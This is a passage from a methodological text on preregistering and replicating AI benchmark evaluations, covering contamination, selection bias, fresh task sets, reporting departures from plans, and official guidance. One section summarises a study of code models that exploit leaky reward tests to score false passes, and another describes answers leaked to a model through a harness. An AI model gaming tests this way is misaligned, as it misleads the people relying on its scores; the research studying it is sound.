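The evaluator can also register a prediction interval, the range where the new score should fall if it differs from the old one only by chance. For a score of 82% on 500 tasks, the range for another 500 is 77% to 87%. With only 50 fresh tasks, the range is 71% to 93%, so a score of 72% would count as a success. Because this rule makes small replications easier to pass, the plan should also set a minimum sample size. The rule is also narrower than the equivalence test, since a new score can fall within the range and still be too low for the people who rely on it.

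The evaluator should state in the plan whether they will combine the two samples. Combining them gives a more precise estimate, but if somebody chose the original result because it looked good, the combined estimate will keep part of the resulting bias.

### Drawing the sample by the original procedure

1. Write down how the original authors found, wrote, filtered and reviewed their tasks, including the dates.
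2. Follow the same steps to produce more tasks than the test needs, with the same authors if possible.
3. Compare old and new tasks on features that do not involve the systems under test, such as length, number of steps and the share of people who solve them.
4. Apply the rule in the plan for correcting any mismatch.
5. Choose the final sample at random and seal it before running any system.

Benchmark authors sometimes filter out tasks that the best current model can solve. If they do this again two years later with a newer model, the remaining tasks will be harder than the original ones, especially for the newer model and models closely related to it. Repeating the original procedure means filtering with the original model, if it is still available.

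An evaluator can avoid the matching problem by writing twice as many tasks as the first test needs and storing a random half. The random split makes the two halves equally hard on average. A clear gap in their scores later must come from something that happened after the split, such as a leak or tuning on the published half. The stored half cannot show whether the result holds for tasks written later, so a newly written sample is still needed.

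### When the score falls

Suppose a system scores 82% on 500 public tasks and 76% on 500 fresh ones. The drop is 6 points, with a 95% interval of 1 to 11 points. Sampling luck alone is unlikely to explain the drop, but it could come from contamination, earlier selection on the public tasks, or harder fresh tasks.

Models trained before the public tasks appeared can help separate these causes, because they cannot have trained on either set. Suppose one such model scores 70% on the public tasks and 65% on the fresh ones. The 5-point drop is an estimate of how much harder the fresh tasks are. The system of interest fell by only 1 point more, so most of its drop is probably due to the harder tasks.

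The extra 1 point is very uncertain. Its 95% interval would extend 7.7 points either side if the two models' results were independent, but they attempted the same tasks, so some of the chance variation cancels. With a correlation of 0.5 between their successes, the interval extends 5.5 points either side, from −4.5 to 6.5. Averaging eight such comparison models instead of using one narrows it to 3.9 points either side, or about −3 to 5. The data are then compatible both with no contamination or selection and with an effect of 4 points, two thirds of the drop.

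Even this interval is valid only if harder tasks lower every model's score by the same amount. If the true drops vary between models with a standard deviation of 2 points, the interval widens to about 5.7 points on either side. Adding tasks or comparison models cannot remove this part of the uncertainty, because nobody knows how sensitive the system being evaluated is to difficulty.

The starting scores matter too. The comparison model's odds of success fell about 20%, from 2.33 to 1.86. If harder tasks cut the other system's odds by the same proportion, its score would fall from 82% to 78.4%. Difficulty would then explain 3.6 points of the drop and leave 2.4 unexplained, compared with 1 if the evaluator simply subtracts the comparison model's drop in percentage points. Neither calculation is obviously right, so the plan should specify which one to use. The choice would matter less if the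 comparison models scored near 82%, but models old enough to be free of contamination are usually weaker.

#### Finding the part due to selection

Old models cannot separate contamination from selection, since both would make the newer system fall further. If the evaluator chose its prompt from twenty candidates on the public tasks, the remedy is to run all twenty on the fresh tasks. They share one model, so they share its training data, and they face the same change in difficulty. If the twenty fall by 2 points on average and the winner falls by 6, selection probably explains about 4. (Using only the losing prompts would overstate this, because some of them lost through bad luck and will recover.)

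Selection can produce a large drop even where contamination is impossible. In *Structural Grid Descriptors Predict Within-Task Solver Success on ARC-AGI*, Pendharkar (2026) studied programs that solve visual puzzles by searching through combinations of fixed operations. These programs are not language models and have no training data that could contain the answers. Pendharkar tested whether simple features of a half-finished grid, such as the number of separate shapes, predict whether a run will succeed. He measured this with AUC, the chance that a feature ranks a successful run above a failed one, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

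When Pendharkar picked the best of 13 features separately for each puzzle, the average AUC was 0.885. On 41 held-out puzzles, one feature registered in advance reached 0.765 (95% interval 0.717 to 0.810). Pendharkar attributes the gap to selection, though some of it may reflect a real advantage, because different features could suit different puzzles and using one feature for all of them loses that advantage. The claim held, since 0.765 is well above chance, but a reader who saw only the first figure would have expected much better predictions.

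### ImageNetV2 and GSM1k

The best-known attempt to rebuild a test set is *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), a study of image classifiers by Benjamin Recht and colleagues. They followed ImageNet's original procedure to collect new photographs from Flickr and asked crowd workers whether each one showed the object on its label. They then selected 10,000 that workers accepted about as often as the original photographs, and this new set became known as ImageNetV2.

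Accuracy on the new test was 11 to 14 points lower. But the models kept nearly the same order, and each extra point on the old test came with about 1.1 points on the new one, so there is reason to doubt that reuse of the old test caused the drop. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder. They had also built a version from the photographs that workers accepted most readily, and average accuracy on it was about 2 points higher than on the original test. The method of selecting photographs had therefore changed average accuracy by about 14 points.

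In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) later traced much of the drop to the matching. Each acceptance rate came from only a few workers, so it measured a photograph's clarity imprecisely. The new photographs came from a pool that was less clear on average, which made a high rating more likely to be partly luck. They therefore tended to be less clear than original photographs with the same rating. After the researchers measured again and corrected for this, about 3.6 of the 11.7 points, give or take 1.5, remained unexplained. An evaluator who matches tasks on human solve rates can make the same mistake if only a few people try each task.

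The results for language models were less uniform. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Hugh Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested for leaks from GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics problems. They had people write a new set of 1,205 problems, GSM1k, without help from language models. They matched the new set to the original on features such as the number of steps and the size of the answers, and people trying to pick out the new problems did hardly better than chance.

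The largest drops were about 8 points in the final version of the paper, compared with 13 in the first version. Several model families, including Phi and Mistral, did worse on the new problems at almost every size. The leading models showed little or no drop, which suggests that the two sets were about equally hard and that difficulty is unlikely to explain the other models' drops. The worked example uses the same reasoning, but a model that solves nearly every problem in both sets might show little drop even if the new set were harder.

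Zhang and colleagues also found that models that could more readily reproduce GSM8K problems tended to show larger gaps. The relation was moderate, so leaked problems are probably only part of the explanation. Buyers can still use the old test to compare models when every model loses about the same amount, as on ImageNetV2, but it can put the wrong model first when some model families lose 8 points and others none.

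### Benchmarks that renew themselves

Some benchmarks now create fresh tasks on a schedule. ArxivRoll makes a new private set every six months, uses it for one round of evaluation, then publishes it and marks it as expired. This prevents developers from training on the tasks before the evaluation and lets outsiders check them afterwards. In one edition, models' rankings on ArxivRoll's three types of task correlated with their Chatbot Arena rankings at 0.61 to 0.76, so the new tasks measure something related to, but different from, what Arena visitors vote for.

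Liang and colleagues treat the gap between public and private scores as a measure of how far a model's public results overstate its ability. They divide the difference between a model's scores on a public and a private benchmark in the same field by the average of the two scores. A model with 80% on a public mathematics test and 60% on the private one would get 20/70, or about 0.29. But the private tasks involve ordering and completing passages from research papers, while public benchmarks use other kinds of question, so a model could score lower on the private tasks even if it had never seen the public questions. The measure is more informative for comparing models, because a model with a much larger gap than the others deserves a closer look, though its developer may only have trained it on the public question format.

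Raw scores from different editions are not comparable either. Liang and colleagues offer a rank-based version of their measure that is comparable across editions as long as the set of models stays the same. For a stability claim, the simplest solution is to run a few unchanged models on every edition and use their scores to estimate the change in difficulty.

*LiveClin* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a medical benchmark built from recent case reports and updated twice a year. The current edition has 1,407 cases and 6,605 questions that follow a patient from the first visit to long-term care. In a pilot study, GPT-5 got up to 45.0% of cases right when they came from the period its training data covered, and nearly 10 percentage points fewer when they appeared after that period. Other models showed the same pattern.

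Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to contamination and outdated knowledge, but their comparison cannot separate the two. Either way, the model is less useful on new patients than its old score suggests. A model with outdated knowledge needs newer information, but a contaminated score was never a fair measure. Before anyone sees the scores, an evaluator could ask physicians which new cases depend on evidence published after the model's training. A drop on the remaining cases could not be due to outdated knowledge, though those cases might still be harder. Testing models trained later could help check whether they are.

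#### Predicting scores before running the tasks

Fresh task families take a lot of work to write, so it would help to know what score to expect from a system on them. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, collected answers from 65 models to 109,564 questions in 163 tasks. They used these answers to fit a statistical model like those exam boards use, in which each question has a difficulty and each AI system has several abilities. To assess a new system, they ask it a few questions, choosing each one based on its previous answers, and then predict its scores on tasks it has not attempted. Their predictions for 112 held-out tasks were off by an average of less than 7 points after 16 questions and less than 6 points after 128.

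The tasks were "held-out" only in the sense that the new system had not attempted them. The models used for fitting had answered all their questions, and the method used those answers to estimate how difficult the questions were. It could not do this for a newly written task family. Krumdick and colleagues also split the tasks at random, and the 163 tasks came from only 27 datasets, so closely related tasks could end up on both sides of the split.

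The predictions are too loose to replace a test with a 5-point margin. If the errors follow a bell curve, an average error of 7 points means that one prediction in twenty misses by more than 17. Part of the average error is noise in the scores themselves. On a task with 128 questions, chance alone would produce an average error of about 3 points at 70% accuracy. The predictions can still identify surprising scores. If a system scores 25 points higher on a popular public benchmark than predicted from its answers elsewhere, an evaluator has a good reason to write fresh tasks of that kind first.

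### Two preregistered replications

*Strangers to Themselves*, the study that recorded thirteen predictions from its development data, is a good example of how to write success rules. It asked language models how often they would behave in certain ways, such as giving up a correct answer when a user objects, and correlated their replies with what they did. Before scoring any predictions on the test data, the researchers used simple formulas to turn each development result into a rule. For example, a claim of low correlation had a limit of the development value plus 0.10, and a claim of no difference had a margin of 0.05. They also wrote down what the paper would say if a claim failed.

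Nine claims held, one held in part and three failed. The table shows two that held and the three that failed.

| Claim | Rule | Result on the test data | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models' reports about themselves barely predict their behaviour | Correlation at most 0.17 | 0.03 | Held |
| Asking about "you" works no better than asking about AI agents in general | Advantage below 0.05 | −0.03 (−0.10 to 0.04) | Held |
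| Leading models know themselves no better than smaller ones | Advantage below 0.05 | 0.02 (−0.12 to 0.17) | Too imprecise |
| Testing models on invented scenarios works better if the scenario writer sees the real questions | Interval above zero | −0.01 (−0.11 to 0.09) | Failed |
| What self-knowledge exists is concentrated in two of the evaluations | Advantage concentrated in those two | −0.11 and 0.03 | Failed |

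The claim about leading models shows why a rule needs a margin. The estimated advantage was close to zero, but the interval reached 0.17, so the researchers reported finding no difference but did not claim to have ruled one out. The last two claims in the table had looked strong in development, where showing the scenario writer the real questions had improved the correlation by 0.22 and the two evaluations had shown advantages of 0.21 and 0.17. The researchers note that the results based on the fewest measurements changed the most, as one would expect if chance had helped make those results stand out.

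The claim about which evaluations leave the most room for self-knowledge held in part. The two evaluations expected to leave the least room came last, but one of the two expected to leave the most came fourth. Nine of the thirteen claims held, but this is not a general success rate, because some rules were much easier to meet than others and all the claims used overlapping data. The study replicated its findings on new items, but these came from the same evaluations as the development data, so the study doesn't show whether the findings hold for other kinds of behaviour.

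In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) repeated an experiment on the same tasks with different models. The study concerns models that learn to write code by trial and error, with a reward whenever a program passes a set of tests. Some tests are leaky, meaning they accept wrong programs. Zhang first trained Qwen2.5-Coder on 250 programming tasks, once with the original tests, about three per task, and once with about a hundred extra tests per task. Zhang then registered three criteria and repeated the study with two other small models. The verdict depended on deepseek-coder, and Llama 3.2 was a further check.

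| | Qwen2.5-Coder (original) | deepseek-coder (deciding replication) | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs confirmed as wrong, among those that passed the leaky tests but failed the extra ones | 47.6% | 45.4% | 62.8% |
| Rank correlation between a task's leakiness before training and its false passes during training | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Extra share of false passes on tasks flagged as leaky | 43.8 points | 45.6 points | 34.4 points |
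| Advantage of the extra tests on unseen tasks whose original tests are leaky | 1.6 points | −1.4 points | Positive but inconclusive |

The first three rows correspond to the registered criteria, and deepseek-coder met all of them. But the criterion for the first row was only 10%, so a result of 15% would also have passed, despite being far below the original 47.6%. The close agreement in the table is therefore better evidence than the verdict. That agreement is partly explained by the training data, since all three models trained on the same 250 tasks with the same leaky tests. The replication shows that the pattern is not peculiar to Qwen2.5-Coder, but it could still be peculiar to these tasks.

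The more detailed results did not carry over. The last row of the table changes sign between Qwen2.5-Coder and deepseek-coder. Zhang also compared the effect of the two kinds of test on each unseen task, and the correlation between deepseek-coder and Llama 3.2 was −0.216. Zhang warns that this figure carries little information because the average effect was close to zero in both models. When there is almost no effect, the differences between tasks are mostly noise, which will not match from one model to another. The results do not confirm task-level effects, but they also give little reason to think that the models respond in opposite ways.

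A further registered experiment doubled the length of training to check whether models would learn to exploit the leaks given more time. Zhang ran 12 new training runs on the two replication models and found no growth under the registered criteria. The experiment was sensitive enough for this result to be informative for deepseek-coder, but for Llama 3.2 it would have missed a rise of about 4 points over the whole run roughly 63% of the time. Zhang reports this difference in sensitivity and calls only the deepseek-coder result a refutation. The runs used new seeds but the same 250 tasks, so it is still unknown whether the results hold on new tasks.

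### Measuring again on a revised test

Testing the same models on an improved benchmark does not replicate the earlier result. For example, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) re-estimated models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228, with many more long ones, and ran the models with different software. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose from 2 hours 17 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, although the model was the same.

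The new tasks, the new software and the luck of a new set of runs could each have contributed to the change. If the two estimates had agreed, that would also have been weak evidence, because they share many tasks and any luck or leaks in them. The original estimate had an interval from about 1 to 4.5 hours, so the new figure does not show that the old one was a mistake. METR had a good reason to revise the test, which was to measure long tasks better, but testing whether the 2025 result was stable would require two other comparisons. One is to run the old tasks with both the old and the new software. The other is to draw new tasks by the old procedure, with the same mix of lengths, and analyse them separately.

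The same caution applies whenever an index changes its contents, as Artificial Analysis did when it moved to 60% private questions. Changes in the analysis alone can also shift results. In March 2026, METR corrected its method and lowered its estimates of recent models' time horizons by up to 20%.

### Are competitions the best standard?

Some researchers argue that competitions should be the gold standard for testing generative AI. In a well-run competition, the organisers write new tasks, keep them secret, and score every entry on them at about the same time. Nobody can train on the tasks or tune a system to them beforehand, and every entrant faces the same difficulty. Old benchmarks lose these advantages once people publish and discuss the tasks.

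This is a strong argument for using competitions to rank the systems that enter them, but a weaker one for claims about stability. A single competition is one sample of tasks, often a small one, and the winner's score is inflated in the same way as the best of twenty. If the organisers show scores during the competition, entrants can tune to the tasks being scored, as Kooklan did with 103 ultrasound images, and only the final set is fresh. The entrants also may not be the systems people use. For example, a competition that requires code to run offline excludes any model available only through its developer's service.

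Scores from successive years are also hard to compare because the tasks may differ in difficulty. If last year's winner scored 60% and this year's scores 58%, the field may have gone backwards or the tasks may have become harder. The organisers can find out by running last year's winning system, unchanged, on this year's tasks. If it now scores 50%, the new winner is 8 points better, and the old system's 10-point drop is an estimate of the extra difficulty plus any luck that inflated its original score.

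Organisers could test stability directly by writing twice as many final tasks as usual, dividing whole task families at random into two batches, and scoring every entry on both. They might set a rule in advance that no entry should overtake another by more than 2 points between the batches. Entrants would do no extra work, though organisers would also have to run twice as many tasks.

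## Reporting departures from the plan and judging the result

Most people who rely on an evaluation, such as buyers and regulators, took no part in it. They receive a finished report and have to work out whether the evaluator fixed the claim in advance and whether the results support the report's conclusions.

### The order of checks

1. Find the plan, and compare its time stamp with the date of the first confirmatory run.
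2. Put the reported claim next to the registered one, and compare the quantity, the change, the margin and the scorer.
3. Count the task families. Every family in the plan should have a result, including any that failed or lost tasks.
4. Ask who held the private tasks and how many queries their log shows.
5. Read the list of departures. Each entry should give the change, the reason, the date and the results the evaluator had seen by then.
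6. Compare the result on fresh tasks with the success rule in the plan.

This order saves work. If there is no plan, the reader can treat every result as exploratory and stop. If the claim changed between the plan and the report, a pass at step 6 may support the planned claim rather than the reported one.

Some plans are much easier to check than others. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) used records of 500 human discussion groups. The researchers used a fixed hash to assign 400 groups to calibration and 100 to the holdout. They put the hashes of both lists in a public registration on 4 July 2026, before generating the held-out simulations. During calibration, they could tune the simulation to match only the rate at which groups improved their answers. An outsider can confirm the date and the lists, but can't confirm that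 nobody ran the simulations earlier. In *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026), the researchers hashed their plan in their own repository and state that they did not deposit it with a registry, so readers have to trust whoever controls the repository.

An empty list of departures is a reason to ask whether the evaluator kept a log, since long projects rarely go exactly to plan.

### Which departures leave a claim confirmatory

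A changed analysis is exploratory if the evaluator had seen any confirmatory results when making the change and the change could have affected the verdict. The evaluator can often still save the original claim by also running the registered analysis and reporting it first.

| Departure | Status of the claim |
|---|---|
| An outage delays the runs by a week; the model version stays the same | Confirmatory |
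| A model becomes unavailable, and the evaluator uses the reserve named in the plan | Confirmatory |
| The evaluator repairs a scoring fault before seeing any scores | Confirmatory, with the repair on record |
| The evaluator repairs a scoring fault after seeing scores | Confirmatory only if the verdict is the same with and without the repair |
| The evaluator changes the margin, the families or the exclusions after seeing scores | Exploratory |
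| The evaluator adds tasks after an inconclusive result, without a rule for doing so | Exploratory |
| Somebody tunes the system on the holdout | Exploratory; a new test needs new tasks |
| The evaluator adds an unplanned analysis | The addition is exploratory; the registered claim keeps its status |

Late repairs are the hardest to judge, because people look harder for faults in results they dislike. Suppose a system solves 50 fewer tasks than before in a family of 840, so its accuracy falls by 6.0 points. The evaluator inspects the tasks that went from right to wrong, finds 20 with faulty tests and removes them. The drop shrinks to 30 tasks out of 820, or 3.7 points. But the evaluator did not inspect the tasks that went from wrong to right, which may contain just as many faults. A fair repair needs a reviewer who inspects tasks without knowing which way they flipped.

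Evaluators can also decide in advance whether later work will count as confirmatory or exploratory. The plan for *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), a study of damage done by AI agents, named three held-out models and a reserve. It also classified any run on frontier models as exploratory, although the criteria for interpreting such a run were already fixed. The researchers later tested Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 and reported the results in full, but left them out of every confirmatory total. This may understate the weight of those results, since the criteria were set first. However, it kept the researchers from adding the newer models to a total only if their results agreed with it.

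### What each outcome allows the evaluator to say

The wordings below are for the coding assistant in the model plan, where the claim was that switching from prompt A to prompt B changes accuracy by at most 5 points in each of six families.

| Outcome | Strongest wording |
|---|---|
| Passes on development tasks; no holdout | "Prompt B scored within 5 points of prompt A on the tasks we used to develop it" |
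| Passes in all six families on the holdout | "On unseen tasks from these six families, the switch changes model X's accuracy by at most 5 points in each" |
| Passes on development tasks, but one family clearly changes by more than 5 points on the holdout | "The claim is false. Accuracy on log parsing fell by 9 points", with the interval |
| Four families pass and two are undecided | "We did not confirm stability in all six families", with all six results |
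| Too few tasks to decide | "This test could not show whether the change exceeds 5 points", with the interval |

Even the second wording covers only the six listed families, not other kinds of task.

When a claim holds in development but fails on the holdout, the development scores cannot offset the holdout result, because the evaluator chose prompt B partly for doing well on the development tasks. If log parsing showed no change in development and a 9-point drop on an equally large holdout, averaging the two would give a 4.5-point drop, which is within the margin, and the claim would wrongly appear to hold.

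If four of six families pass, "stable in four families" is a different claim from the registered one. That claim requires Holm's procedure, which the plan must have included. Otherwise, the four families are only good candidates for the next test.

A reader can sometimes tell that a test was too small before looking at its results. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) compares versions of a small model that trains on tasks it proposed itself, and chooses between them by counting the task families in which the new version does better. With four families, even four wins would happen by chance one time in 16, so no result could meet the 5% threshold. With 15 families the new version needs 12 wins, and with 25 it needs 18. Tied families do not count, so the evaluator should plan for more than the minimum. If the new version has an 80% chance of winning each untied family, it will pass a test with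 25 of them 89% of the time.

Evaluators should also state when they had no holdout set. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for testing the advice that language models give to industrial operators, has no held-out cases in its first release, so its documentation directs users to describe their results as evaluations on the released cases, not as evidence about unseen ones.

Negative results need to be worded with equal care. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* tested rules for stopping a model's reasoning early once its answers agree. The researchers set three limits on the acceptable loss and promised not to relax them. No rule met the strictest limit, and they reported that as the finding. It supports the claim that none of the rules they tried was safe enough, but not the stronger claim that no such rule exists.

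### The checks applied to four studies

In *What Does a Harness Repair?*, Xu and Chen (2026) report four preregistered studies with an unusually full log of what went wrong. A *harness* is everything around a fixed model that affects its score, including the prompts, token limits, retry rules and the program that reads the answers. Software can search for a better harness by proposing changes and keeping those that raise the score.

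The project grew out of one such search, around a small model tuned on data about ageing. The search found a change that seemed to correct failed answers, and the gain replicated on a second batch of questions. Later audits found that the software had been sending the model the correct answer to each question as part of the conversation. The replication did not reveal this because it used the same software. The audits also found that the gain came from questions where the starting set-up had given no readable answer.

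#### Plans, claims and reused questions

Each of the four plans has a hash and a recorded time, and Xu and Chen registered the fourth with the Open Science Framework. They disclose that they wrote the second and third plans after seeing earlier results, and that pilot data had already shown the likely direction of two hypotheses in the first plan. The second study tested a larger model on the same questions as the first. It can show whether the findings extend to that model, but it did not test them on new questions.

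The second study also shows why readers should compare a claim with what the evaluator measured. With Qwen3-14B, two harnesses raised accuracy on the ageing questions from 20.3% to 54.0% and 54.5%, and the gain persisted on separate questions. But giving the most common correct answer every time, without reading the question, would score 53.9%. The result therefore supports the claim that the harnesses raised accuracy by about 34 points, but not that they made the model good at these questions.

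#### Four tests or eight?

In the third study, Xu and Chen registered the comparison with a constant answer as a test. The plan set out eight such tests, with two search runs for each combination of two models and two benchmarks. Screening then showed that both models already beat the constant answer on one benchmark, BoolQ, so the plan's rules made the four BoolQ tests descriptive. The other four, on the sentiment of financial news, stayed confirmatory. A summary field in the analysis report therefore lists 4 tests, but the registration fixes the number at 8 whatever the screening shows, and the adjusted intervals use 8.

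The number of tests determines how wide the intervals are, so an evaluator who could choose it afterwards could change the verdict. Dividing a 5% error rate among four tests gives 98.75% intervals, and dividing it among eight gives 99.375% intervals, which are about 9% wider. Suppose a harness has to beat the constant answer by more than 5 points, and it wins by 8 with a standard error of 1.15. The lower end of the interval is 5.1 with four tests, so the harness passes, but 4.9 with eight, so the result is inconclusive.

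The discrepancy doesn't change the result here. All four harnesses had estimates of 14 to 20 points and passed with the wider intervals, so they would also pass with the narrower ones. Using four might have been reasonable, since the screening used separate questions, but the plan had ruled it out.

#### Departures large and small

In the fourth study, Xu and Chen tested whether harness searches neglect the rarer answer when the search questions are unbalanced. In their plan, they promised to record hashes of every request before the first run on held-back questions. The software saved each hash just before sending the request, but they did not commit the lists in advance. They disclosed this beforehand in a note, without calling it a deviation. After they had read the results, Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, pointed out in an independent review that under their own rules any deviation made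 every result descriptive. They accepted this and reran the analysis. All 8,426 numbers stayed the same, but 5 of 12 claims were no longer labeled as having met their criteria.

By the table above, this departure would not have made the claims exploratory, because it changed no question, request or decision rule. It did remove one way for readers to check that nobody had altered the requests. But Xu and Chen had registered a stricter rule, and waiving it after seeing five successes would have been a worse departure than the missing hashes. Researchers can avoid this problem by specifying in the plan which departures are serious.

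In the third study, the researchers changed the rules for when a search stops or restarts. They made the change before running anything on the held-back questions, so the tests of the selected harnesses are still sound. However, the original code would have halted some of those searches, and nobody knows which harnesses it would have chosen. The confirmatory claim therefore covers the selected harnesses but not the registered search procedure.

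Xu and Chen noticed only after seeing the outputs that a rule in the first study could be read two ways. They report the totals under both readings. One gives four failed predictions and five inconclusive ones, and the other gives three failed and six inconclusive.

#### When replication repeats the error

Xu and Chen also planted known faults in the measuring software, one at a time, to see whether a second batch of questions would show the same distortion. It did in 9 of the 20 cases they could assess. In 7 of the 9, the design largely fixed the size of the distortion, so the count is weak evidence of how common such faults are elsewhere. The cases do show that a result can meet its rule on fresh tasks and still be wrong. Readers should ask to see some of the exact text sent to the model. An easier check is to compare each request's length with its expected length, which is one of the checks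 that exposed the leaked answers in the original search. This check raised no false alarms on seven sound versions of the software, whereas one rule for inspecting the inputs raised them on all seven.

### What published reports disclose

Few reports contain enough information for these checks. Angulo and colleagues, who proposed the five routes of contamination, registered an audit of 41 documents, made up of 21 released by seven organisations and 20 evaluation papers. Only 13% stated the elicitation budget, which is the effort the evaluator put into getting the model's best performance, and none addressed all five routes.

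The two coders, who had no part in designing the audit, often disagreed. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Across 29 documents, kappa ranged from 0.00 to 0.35 depending on the item, while a single coder repeating the work reached 0.84. The scores between coders were low partly because kappa falls when nearly every document gets the same code. If two coders both mark an item absent in 90% of documents, and each marks it present in a different 5%, they agree 90% of the time but kappa is slightly below zero.

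That does not explain all the disagreement. Of the five items where no single code dominated, two missed a threshold meant to allow for this effect. One of those two covered whether the document addressed answers acquired during the test. The coders disagreed mostly about when an item applied, and less about what a document said. The 13% is therefore a rough figure, though the audit leaves little doubt that disclosure is poor. The audit also shows that a checklist needs precise rules for "not applicable" before anyone uses it to grade reports.

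Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, used an automated tool to examine results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result, such as the temperature or the prompt template. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in about half of cases. The tool reads shared databases, so some missing settings may appear in the original reports.

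Even a complete evaluation card would not show that the plan was made before the evaluation was run, because Reuel and colleagues fill their cards from published material and leave earlier commitments to preregistration systems. Readers also need to know who did the testing. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most of the evaluation reports it analysed left out the auditors' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and their access to the system.

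### What official guidance asks for

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Best Practice*, a guide for outside evaluators who run existing, automatically scored benchmarks. The Network brings together government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, and its British member, UK AISI (2026), describes the guide as the Network's first best-practice guidance. *Best Practice* recommends that evaluators specify what they are testing for before they start. If they adjust the prompts or the scoring along the way, it recommends that they record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

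An evaluator could follow this advice and still choose the final set-up after seeing scores, but readers would know about the other attempts. The guidance does not cover how to interpret results, including what an evaluator may claim after a failed or inconclusive test. It also excludes tests of how models tend to behave and, for the most part, tests of agents, which the Network may cover later.

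The document builds on NIST's guidance on automated benchmark evaluations, AI 800-2, and in July it still cited the initial public draft from January 2026. That draft compares writing down criteria in advance to scientific preregistration. Researchers who want independent audits of leading AI developers go further and recommend registering the evaluation protocol before anyone knows the results. They also want auditors to have deep access to confidential information, which would make it easier to check logs that a developer will not publish.

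*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), points out that developers, government agencies and independent researchers have different disclosure norms because their interests differ. It offers general principles meant for all three.

#### Should a holdout be a minimum requirement?

The Network says only that keeping questions private can reduce the risk of contamination. There is a good case for a stronger recommendation, because without a holdout, a registered plan cannot rule out that the system had already seen the answers or that the analysts had tuned their method to the tasks.

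Outside evaluators mostly use benchmarks that other people wrote, and many of those are already public. An evaluator with only 200 tasks who withholds half raises the standard error of the final score by about 40%. Other people also cannot correct faults in tasks they never see. Requiring a private holdout set for every evaluation would rule out many small evaluations that are useful as long as nobody overstates their results.

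A better minimum would depend on the claim. Evaluators who say that a result holds on unseen tasks should have tested it on a holdout or a fresh sample. Evaluators without either could still publish, but with wording that limits the result to the tasks they ran, as ADMITBench does.
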